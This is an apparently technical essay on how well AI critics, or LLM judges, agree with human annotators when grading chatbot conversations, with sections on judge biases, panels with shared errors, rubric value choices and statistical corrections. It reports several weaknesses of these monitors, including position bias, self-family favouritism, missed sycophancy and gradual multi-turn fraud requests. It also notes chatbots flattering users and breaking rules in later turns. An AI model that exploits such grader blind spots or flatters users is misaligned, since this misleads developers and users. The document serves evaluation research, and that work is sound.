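There is some evidence that critics do worse on real conversations than on simulated ones. Liao and colleagues trained a small critic, CompanionGuard, on simulated dialogues. Its F1 score was 0.77 on other dialogues of the same kind but 0.59 on the Replika conversations of Ren and colleagues, even though the Replika collection has a larger share of unsafe conversations, which normally makes a high F1 score easier to reach. On another collection of real companion conversations, with a smaller share of unsafe ones, the score was 0.42. Some of the decline may come from annotators using a different threshold for what counts as unsafe, and a large general model's score would probably fall less than a small specialised one's. Still, a kappa from simulated dialogues is best read as an optimistic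 estimate of agreement with annotators on real conversations.

Length is another difference. The Replika conversations average seven messages, and the human checks for *EUDAIMONIA* covered only single replies to an opening message. Many faults appear later in a conversation. When Liao and colleagues ran dialogues with seven exchanges, 84% of the unsafe ones first became unsafe after the opening reply. In Huang and colleagues' test with simulated users, when a chatbot's first reply obeyed a rule, the chatbot broke that rule within the next three exchanges in 46% of cases. A critic that judges one reply as well as a person does may still fail to account for what a chatbot promised ten turns earlier.

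### Safety, quality and ethics

The evidence that critics agree with human annotators is strongest for safety, at least where the rubric names a harmful act and the critic only has to decide whether it occurred. Liao and colleagues tested three critics on such questions, and all three reached an overall kappa of at least 0.78. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 matched people in 97.5% of comparisons about invented personal information, a similarly concrete question. The evidence is much weaker for subtler harms such as manipulation, and for rare faults in well-behaved chatbots, where the kappas depend on a handful of cases.

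How closely a critic matches human annotators depends on which aspect of the conversation it judges. Deng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human rating of each dialogue. This correlation is 1 if both put the dialogues in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| What GPT-4o and people rated | Rank correlation | Reliability of the average human rating |
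| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Respectful tone | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.34 | 0.69 |

A critic can judge empathy and tone from the wording of a reply, but to judge specificity and engagement it must compare the reply with what the user said. GPT-4o may have mistaken length for substance. Deng and colleagues found that two of the chatbots earned decent engagement scores with long, repetitive answers.

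Critics can also overestimate how often an agent achieves the customer's goal. Singh and colleagues looked at telecom conversations in which the voice agent had misheard the customer. The agent still achieved the customer's goal in 5% of them according to the human baseline, but in 27% and 32% according to the critics. If a developer used the critics' judgments to reward the agent, most of the rewards for recovering from such errors would go to conversations that people considered failures.

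In the retail conversations, the study reports correlations above 0.9 between human and critic scores across ten measures. One measure, a count of turns, raises these correlations because its values are around 2, while the others mostly lie between 0 and 1. Without it, the published averages give correlations of about 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.76 for GPT-5.

Ethics has the weakest support, with a correlation of 0.34 between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ones. Human ratings of ethical guidance are about as reliable as those of tone in this data, although Deng and colleagues suggest that people agree less about fine-grained ethical judgments. The reliability of the ethics ratings is 0.69, so an ideal critic could still reach a correlation of roughly 0.83 with them. The sample is small, and GPT-4o's true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-4o is also an old critic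 by now, and newer models may do better.

Results for newer critics on sycophancy aren't very encouraging, however. In the second check by Huang and colleagues, people agreed with one another on flattery in 90% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them in only 70%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65%. On deference (going along with a user's questionable claims), people agreed with one another in 80% of cases, and the critics agreed with them in 70 to 75%. These figures don't show whether the critics missed flattery or saw it where people didn't, and that difference matters for training.

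A critic can also agree with the annotators and still be wrong. A person and a critic who saw only the first reply about the parking fine would probably both accept the 30 days. Disagreement can also mean that the annotators are wrong. When people disagreed with OpenAI's fact-checker about errors, the fact-checker was right more often than they were. Agreement is even harder to interpret on ethical questions. If the annotators and the critic both prefer the reply that warmly takes the side of the man who quarrelled with his sister, they may both just like agreeable answers.

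## What critics miss

A critic's errors have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another. Showing the critic more of the conversation won't stop it from favoring the first of two answers, and adding a second critic won't supply a fact that the user left out.

### What the text leaves out

A man asked a chatbot whether to stop speaking to his sister, and the critic reviewing the conversation had only his account of their quarrel. Suppose 100 users describe a relative as manipulative, and the description is fair in 70 cases. If nothing in the wording distinguishes the fair accounts from the unfair ones, a critic that believes every user misjudges 30 relatives, and a more capable model can't do better.

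The critic also seldom learns what the user did next. If a chatbot gives 100 people the wrong deadline for an appeal and five come back to complain, the other 95 conversations look like successes. Some of those users will have found the right date in their letter in time, but others will have missed the deadline. Bad answers that please the user are even harder to detect, and the critic never sees conversations that the developer excludes from review.

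A reply that looks harmful may have made little difference. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much language models help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, using ordinary web search as the baseline. It found that the models gave minimal practical help with complex crime, while open models retrained to remove their safeguards gave substantially more. A critic has no such baseline, so its severity score partly measures how alarming the subject is. The conversation also never includes the person who might lose money to the scam.

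Interviewing users afterwards, as Anthropic has proposed for personal guidance, would fill some of these gaps, though it would reach the man and not his sister. A developer can also let the critic answer "cannot tell". In the example of the 100 relatives, this would replace 30 confident errors with 100 abstentions. The abstentions better reflect what the critic can know, but they give the developer nothing to train on. The effect of missing context is easier to measure when the missing information is in an earlier message or another conversation.

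### Risk that builds up over time

A request that seems harmless on its own can mean something different in light of earlier messages. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) recommends judging whole conversations for this reason. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of its examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as a way to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Together, the questions can show that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target, even though someone with good intentions could have asked any one of them. AISI likewise found that splitting a fraud into a series of harmless-looking questions got more help from the models.

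Anthropic's tests use a second model as the user, so each message responds to the chatbot's last reply. The chatbot fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This rule makes sense for dangerous information, where a single bad reply can do harm, but it also gives the critic more chances to raise a false alarm. If a critic wrongly faults 2% of appropriate replies, independently each time, a conversation with 20 appropriate replies fails about one time in three. A stricter second check of the reply that caused the failure would remove many of these false alarms.

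Developers have to decide how much of the conversation to give the critic when it scores a reply. If it is given only the latest exchange, it misses how earlier messages change the reply's meaning. If it is given the full conversation, it may score a harmless reply as worse because the user's messages were hostile or suggestive. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) scored models throughout long conversations in which the user kept pursuing a harmful aim, and found that a safe first reply did not guarantee safe later ones. The paper also compared scoring with the full conversation against scoring turn by turn, and notes that its safety rates depend partly on the judge. A developer can score replies both ways and have people read those on which the scores differ.

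Conversation length affects factual accuracy as well as safety. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in conversations of different lengths and structures, and found some weaknesses that appeared only over several turns. A critic that reviews only a chatbot's answers to single questions may therefore miss errors the chatbot makes on the same questions later in a long conversation.

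OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to give ChatGPT context it would otherwise lack. A model trained for safety reasoning writes *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern, currently suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to warning signs within a single long conversation.

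| Where the earlier warning signs were | Improvement in safe replies, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe replies, harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the same long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| In other conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI reports these large gains on cases it designed to be difficult, but gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe replies to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

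Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average doesn't show how serious the errors were. If the lowest possible score is 1, two-thirds of the summaries could have lost a single point, or one in six could have received a 1 while the rest received a 5. The difference matters because a false note about a planned attack could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent person with suspicion. OpenAI doesn't publish the distribution of scores or explain who did the scoring.

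The critic needs the same context as the chatbot. Suppose a user writes one day about wanting to hurt a colleague, and the next day asks when the evening shift at a certain warehouse ends. ChatGPT has a safety summary of the first conversation, so it declines to answer. A critic that reads only the second conversation marks the refusal as overcautious because the question looks harmless, and training on that judgment weakens the safeguard. Giving the critic the summary prevents this, but if the summary is wrong, the critic will approve the chatbot's mistake.

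### Regulated advice and languages other than English

Critics agree more about obvious danger than about advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six critics 356 replies written by GPT-4o mini. Of these, 300 answered requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as hiring. The other 56 answered requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The researchers then translated everything into five languages with Google Translate.

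The table shows how often two critics gave the same verdict on whether a reply was safe. It also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators.

| Language | Advice and decisions: same verdict | Alpha | Violence, self-harm and crime: same verdict | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| French | 77% | −0.02 | 90% | 0.61 |
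| Arabic | 79% | −0.01 | 91% | 0.60 |
| Farsi | 77% | −0.02 | 91% | 0.56 |
| Hindi | 75% | −0.03 | 90% | 0.48 |
| Telugu | 78% | −0.04 | 90% | 0.42 |

The critics agreed about advice no more than they would by chance. The paper concludes that language models are poor judges of such replies, but it has no human labels, so it measures inconsistency and can't show which critic was right. Much of the disagreement may come from one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields at all. If it alone dissented on about four-fifths of the replies and the other five critics always agreed, pairs of critics would still give the same verdict 74% of the time on average. The critics may have read the replies similarly but applied different rules.

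The evidence on languages is less clear than the falling alphas suggest. On violence, alpha drops from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, but the share of identical verdicts hardly changes. Alpha falls when nearly all verdicts are the same, and with only 56 replies, a few labels can change it considerably. The published results for French and Farsi advice are identical on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.

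When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same advice in two languages, its safety verdicts matched only 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 87% of the time. Poor translations may explain some of the mismatches. GPT-4o mini was perfectly consistent across all six languages, but only because it gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict, which made it useless for finding unsafe advice.

Some of these errors occur when a reply leaves something out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini's English and Hindi verdicts and found that it often failed to flag replies that predicted a credit score or settled a visa question without any warning. In one case, it rated the Hindi version of a reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but rated the English version safe. Anthropic describes a related error, in which a judge passes a reply with harmful information because the reply also carries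 a warning.

Critics overlook rules more easily when the rubric is long. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply to a parent who asked about giving a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The reply called melatonin generally safe, suggested trying it for a few weeks and did not mention a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the reply against only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it used the whole Model Spec, which contains that rule. All the models tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew, and the longer list nearly always made them more lenient.

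Training the judge to be consistent helped, and so did automatically rewriting the rules to make them clearer, but asking it to reason in a fixed structure did not reliably help. A developer can also check one rule at a time, but this costs more and raises more false alarms. If each of 50 rules wrongly flags 1% of sound replies, and these errors are independent, about 40% of sound replies will fail at least one rule. It therefore seems best to choose the few rules that matter for a conversation and check those separately. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so a critic reviewing medical or financial advice also needs access to reliable facts and a rubric that lists exactly which warnings a reply should contain.

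### Order, length and tone

Critics make some errors that have nothing to do with the subject of the conversation. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance lists several, including a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of the options and too much weight on grammar and formatting.

The order in which two replies appear can change which one a critic chooses. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The judges chose a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of cases, and Gemma did so in 78.8%.

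Indecision can't explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks the better reply with probability $p$, whatever the order, and its two verdicts are independent, they contradict each other with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half, where it equals 50%. A judge that reverses its choice more often than that must be responding to the order of the answers, and these judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. They were fairly weak, older models, so a frontier critic would probably do better. *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), from the benchmarking company Fronset, found a much smaller effect on scores. Across 54,334 judgments, the answer shown first averaged 7.87 out of 10 and the one shown last averaged 7.73.

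The damage to training depends on how the developer orders the replies. If the order is random, a preference for the first reply acts like random error and weakens the signal. If the new model's reply always comes second, the same preference biases the verdicts against the new model. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the preference, but every pair with contradictory verdicts becomes a tie. With Awuni and colleagues' judges, 2,000 judgments of 1,000 pairs would produce a clear preference on fewer than half of the pairs.

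Length is harder to correct because the bias can go either way. A critic may favor a long answer because it has more chances to satisfy each item in a rubric, or a short one because it contains less to object to. In Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, judges picked answers that were shorter on average in 17 of 22 tasks and longer in the other five. For newsletter copy, the chosen answers averaged 627 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 1,368, but for summaries the judges preferred longer answers. A shorter newsletter may simply be better, so we can't tell from the company's data whether the judges were biased or judging well. The data still suggest that a fixed penalty for long answers would make some verdicts worse.

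To isolate the effect of style, Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a model rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways without changing its content, including more confident, more cautious, more formal, more conversational, longer and shorter. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two versions of the same advice the same safety verdict only 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time. The other four critics reached at least 97%, largely because they gave nearly all the advice the same verdict.

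A critic is sometimes right to change its verdict when a response is reworded. "You will get the visa" and "you may get the visa" can lead a person to make different plans, so a critic has good reason to object more to the confident version. A switch from formal to conversational wording should not change the verdict. Developers can test critics on pairs of responses that differ only in formality and count how often the verdict changes. Averaging verdicts over several rewordings would also reduce the effect of style, but it would take several times as much compute.

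### Judging its own or a related model's text

Favouritism towards a related model is difficult to measure, because the favoured model may really be better. In Awuni and colleagues' study, Qwen wrote the strongest answers. A simple comparison of how much the Qwen judge supported Qwen and other models suggested a bias of 16 percentage points, while Yi, the weakest writer, seemed to have none. The researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same writer:

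| Writer of the answers | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Qwen and Yi both have a bias of 7.6 points, and the average across the four families is 6.7. Each judge in this study rated answers from a smaller model in the same family, not its own answers. The bias remained when the researchers accounted for human preferences on a subset of the answers.

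Familiar wording probably explains part of the bias. On average, a judge gave tokens in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove familiarity caused the bias.

On average, the bias disappeared when judges had no wording to recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rate everyone's choices from 1 to 7. The average advantage for a model's own choices was 0.003 points, after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Individual judges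 varied considerably, however, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased.

The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. The judges gave ratings about 0.4 points higher with the label "your own selection" than with "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten showed a difference in this direction. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a smaller difference in Anthropic's similar test, so the size of the effect depends on the model and the task.

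Both studies can be right. Awuni and colleagues think much of the bias works through familiar phrasing, which Chae and colleagues removed but which is common in real conversations. Hiding the chatbot's name is therefore not enough, and a critic from another model family is the better safeguard. Anthropic's guidance for research on users' wellbeing suggests considering a different model as grader, although its own study of personal guidance used Claude to judge Claude.

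AI judges also seem to favour their own model family when rating safety, but not enough to reverse most comparisons. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After accounting for differences in the judges' strictness and the tested models' behaviour, each judge was on average modestly more lenient towards its own family, but the ranking of the tested models barely changed.

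Self-judgment can be useful despite these biases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the text. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But these assessments mainly concern what the user wanted. Claude can recognise a malicious request without finding fault with its own answer, so the result is little evidence that it would notice its own flattery. The test also measured Claude against another classifier, which may share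 some of Claude's blind spots.

### Panels that share their mistakes

A panel of critics corrects one member's bias only if the others don't share it. Researchers measure the overlap with the correlation between two critics' errors. It is 0 if one critic's mistakes are no guide to the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same cases. A panel of $n$ critics with an average error correlation of $\rho$ gives about as much information as this number of independent ones:

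$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on general preferences between answers. The three therefore count as only $3/(1+2\times0.56)$, or about 1.4, independent critics, even though they come from three companies. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent critics would.

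| Panel | Preferences judged | Error correlation | Worth in independent critics | Majority correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | General | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| | Safety | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | General | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| | Safety | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| The same six and five small open-weight models | General | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
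| | Safety | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

Adding the small models is the most effective remedy in the table, because their errors differ from those of the frontier models. It raised the majority's accuracy on safety from 67.3% to 71.3%, but that is only 12 more of the 300 pairs. The eleven critics together did about as well as a typical one of GPT, Claude and Grok, whose individual accuracy averaged 71%. Independent errors also don't help if the critics are inaccurate, since three critics that guessed at random would count as three independent critics, but their majority would be right only half the time.

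Other studies also find that judges share errors, but disagree about whether panels are worthwhile. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every dataset, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

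In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, a panel beat each of its members. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. A panel probably helps most when no member is clearly the best, because otherwise the others mainly outvote the best one.

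Difficult cases alone can't explain shared errors. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item and estimated that it accounted for only about 7% of the lost accuracy in the main test. Similar training data and methods are a plausible cause, but neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues established the cause.

The overlap can also make a comparison of two chatbots look more certain than it is. If ten critics judge 100 pairs of replies, a developer may count the 1,000 votes as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, counting this way produced a significant difference that disappeared when they treated each pair as one observation. In training, keeping only the pairs on which all critics agree removes many random errors but leaves the shared ones, which a chatbot learns to exploit under heavy optimization.

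### Value choices inside a rubric

Even if every critic read perfectly, some would still disagree about what a chatbot should do. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected to a chatbot giving any financial advice, and other critics didn't. A test that counts refusals rewards a chatbot for declining to talk about suicide, but according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic regards refusing to engage with a user in crisis as a failure. A rubric line such as "the reply is safe" implicitly decides whether a chatbot should give financial advice or talk about suicide.

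Vague criteria leave their interpretation to the critic. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also asked whether replies were culturally sensitive. On the requests about violence, self-harm and crime, alpha was close to zero in every language. The same critic sometimes assessed whether the reply mentioned the user's culture and sometimes whether it avoided stereotypes. Clearer wording would make the verdicts more consistent, but only because whoever wrote the criterion would have chosen one meaning.

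Human labels can hide the same choice. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* covers a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology of the usual practice, a majority vote among three to five people. If 60% of people prefer the reply that supports the man against his sister and 40% prefer the one that asks for her side, the majority label records only the first preference. Thousands of similar labels train the chatbot as though nobody held the other view. The researchers found that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per example.

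One argument for a single published standard is that it makes the developer accountable. Users can read it, journalists can point to replies that break it, and the developer can't quietly change its meaning between releases. A single standard also protects against a subtle form of sycophancy. If users could choose a standard that puts loyalty to them first, the critic would reward the chatbot for taking their side, and the measured rate of flattery would fall because the definition had changed.

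Supporters of several standards can reply that publishing a choice doesn't make it neutral. A few employees of one company write the document, but the chatbot's users have very different ideas about family duty, religion and when to trust a doctor. A critic that applies one view to all of them will mark some good advice as faulty. The developer won't notice, because the critic's verdicts will look consistent.

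Both arguments apply more to some criteria than to others. Whether the appeal period is 14 days doesn't depend on the user's values, and there is little reason to have several standards for honesty or for instructions that help someone commit violence. For contested advice, a developer could run the critic under two or three published rubrics and compare the verdicts. Suppose that, of 100 replies about family quarrels, 30 fail a rubric that stresses family ties and 10 fail one that stresses independence, with 5 failing both. The developer can train against those 5 with some confidence. For the 30 that fail only one rubric, the developer has to decide which values to apply, and should publish that decision before training on them.

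## How to check a critic against human annotators

To check a critic, a developer has people judge some of the same conversations and counts where their labels differ from its verdicts. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the rubric, the critic's model and its prompt before anyone looks at results.
2. Draw the sample from the conversations that the critic will judge in use, and record each conversation's chance of selection.
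3. Have at least two people label every conversation independently, without seeing the critic's verdict.
4. Save those first labels, then settle disputes by a rule chosen in advance, such as a third person's decision.
5. Count the critic's misses and false alarms separately for each kind of fault.
6. Use these error rates to correct the fault rates that the critic reports.
7. Repeat the check after any change to the critic, the rubric or the chatbot.

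The developer needs one set of conversations for improving the rubric and another for testing the critic. Otherwise the rubric's wording will fit the test conversations better than new ones.

A second annotator helps most when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations contain a fault, and one annotator finds all 10 but also wrongly marks 1% of the sound ones. That adds about 100 false faults, so a perfect critic would appear to have a recall of only 9%. If a second annotator independently makes mistakes at the same rate, and a conversation counts as faulty only when both mark it, about one false fault remains. Real annotators share some mistakes and miss some faults, so a third person should read the conversations they disagree on.

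Annotators' first labels are worth saving because they show how much people agree before any discussion. Both the annotators and the critic need a "cannot tell" option, because otherwise they would have to guess, and a guess that differed from the other side's would count as an error.

### Agreement, recall, precision and kappa

Suppose the check covers 1,000 randomly drawn conversations and gives this invented result:

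| | People found a fault | People found no fault | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic flagged it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Critic passed it | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The critic and the annotators agree on 960 conversations, or 96%, but a critic that never flags anything would agree with them on 950, or 95%.

The annotators found 50 faults and the critic caught 30 of them, so its recall is 60%. The critic raised 50 flags and 30 were right, so its precision is also 60%. The two are equal only because the critic flagged as many conversations as the annotators did. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound conversations that the critic flags, is 20 out of 950, or 2.1%.

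Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The critic and the annotators each label 5% of conversations faulty. If they did so at random, they would agree on "fault" in 0.25% of cases and on "no fault" in 90.25%, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.905. With an observed agreement of 0.96, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, which is within the range of the published comparisons. The critic that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

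Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. If the same critic, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, reviewed conversations of which only 0.5% were faulty, agreement would rise to 98% but kappa would fall to 0.20. A developer comparing the two kappas might conclude that the critic had become worse. Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, so they are more useful to publish, together with the number of cases behind them. With only 50 faults in the sample, the critic's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

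An overall figure can also hide a blind spot. Suppose that 40 of the 50 faults are factual errors and the critic caught 28 of them, while the other 10 are flattery and it caught 2. Recall is 70% for factual errors and 20% for flattery. Ten cases are too few to measure recall for flattery well, since the true value could be anything from 6% to 51%, but they are enough to justify collecting more examples.

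### Rare faults

Suppose a fault occurs in 0.01% of messages, the rate OpenAI found for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a critic catches 95% of faulty messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound ones. In a million messages, the critic would catch 95 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 sound ones. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags, or about 9%, would be right.

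For half the flags to be right, the critic could wrongly flag no more than about one sound message in 10,500. An ordinary test can't establish such a low rate, because a critic that wrongly flags none of 1,000 sound messages could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, three times the rate in the example.

Developers often check only the flagged cases, since those are few and easy to find. This measures precision but not recall, because the missed faults are all in cases nobody read. In the table of 1,000 conversations, a reviewer who read only the 50 flagged ones would find 30 real faults whether the critic had missed 20 others or 200.

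To estimate a recall of $s$ to within a margin of $d$ with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly this many true cases:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

For a recall of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, $n$ is 246. If 0.01% of messages have a fault, a random sample would need about 2.5 million messages to include 246 faulty ones. If two people each spent a minute on every message, this would take about 40 person-years of full-time work.

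### Drawing the sample

A developer can reduce the work by dividing the conversations into groups, called strata, and labelling a larger share of the groups in which faults are likely. Each labelled conversation then receives a weight equal to the number of conversations it represents. In this invented example, people label 1,000 out of a million conversations:

| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults |
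| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The critic flagged it | 2,000 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Unflagged, but suspicious for another reason | 20,000 | 400 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| All others | 978,000 | 400 | 0 | 2,445 | 0 |

A conversation could count as suspicious because the user complained, another company's model flagged it, or a low-compute classifier like the one in LASER gave it a high score. The critic seems to have caught 60 of 68 faults (88% recall) without weights, but an estimated 600 of 1,000 (60%) with them.

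Even the 60% may be far too high. If people find no faults in 400 conversations, the fault rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean some 7,300 faults in the last group and a recall of only 7%. To rule out more than 100 faults there, people would have to read about 29,000 of those conversations and find none. The 60% therefore measures recall only among conversations that something had marked as suspicious.

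A developer can also estimate recall by having people insert a known fault into some conversations like those in the last group, then counting how many of these faults the critic finds. OpenAI tested CriticGPT this way on computer code. This method gives as many true cases as the developer is willing to pay for. But people tend to insert the faults they can think of, and a critic may find those more easily than faults that arise naturally. The developer can estimate recall on both planted and natural faults and investigate if the results are far apart.

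### Correcting the reported rate

Once the critic's errors are known, the developer can correct the rate it reports. As in the discussion of replays, a critic with recall $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$ reports a rate of $m = s\,r + f(1-r)$ when the true rate is $r$. Solving this for $r$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$r = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

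Suppose the critic from the table of 1,000 conversations flags 3% of the next month's conversations. It would flag 2.1% even if none were faulty. Subtracting that leaves 0.9 points, and dividing by 0.58, the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate, gives a true fault rate of about 1.5%, half the share flagged. When faults are common, the critic flags too few conversations instead. If a fifth were faulty, it would flag only about 14%.

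The formula fails if recall equals the false-alarm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes a condition that rules out this case. Such a critic flags faulty and sound conversations equally often, so its flags give no information about which conversations are faulty. When the two rates are close, small errors in measuring them cause large errors in the result.

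*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the critic's errors. If the 3% comes from 100,000 new conversations, the interval for the true rate runs from 0 to about 3.1%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 20 false alarms. More human labels would therefore narrow the interval, but more verdicts from the critic would barely change it. Most of those labels should go to sound conversations, about 19 for each faulty one in this example, whereas measuring recall requires labels on faulty ones. The developer therefore has to decide whether the true rate or recall matters more before drawing the sample.

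Lee and colleagues also consider ignoring the critic and estimating the rate from human labels alone, which would work better in the example. If people labelled 1,000 of the new conversations and 1.5% were faulty, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points, half as wide as with the critic. When they tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers, human labels alone gave the more precise estimate in all seven cases. By their formula, a critic that is equally accurate on faulty and sound conversations has to be right at least 85% of the time to improve on human labels alone, and more than 99% of the time if the fault occurs in 1% of conversations.

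The critic still has an advantage, because the developer can reuse the same human labels. Suppose its flag rate falls from 5% one month to 3% the next, while its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. The uncertainty about false alarms cancels out, and the corrected rate falls by about 3.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 4.5. So the critic may measure a change in the rate fairly well even when it measures the rate itself poorly.

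### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the critic only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\hat r = \bar y + \lambda\,(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the labelled sample that people found faulty, $m_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the same sample that the critic flagged, and $m_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all conversations that it flagged. $\lambda$ determines how much weight the estimate gives to the critic's flags. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

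Suppose the 1,000 labelled conversations come from a month with 100,000 others, and the critic flags 5% of the sample but only 4.6% of the rest. The sample then probably contains slightly too many faults. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.57, which lowers the estimate from 5% to 4.8%. The margin of error also shrinks, from about 1.4 percentage points to 1.1, the same improvement as labelling about 500 more conversations by hand. With a useless critic, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the method would return the human result. This makes the method the safer choice when the developer can label a fresh random sample each time.

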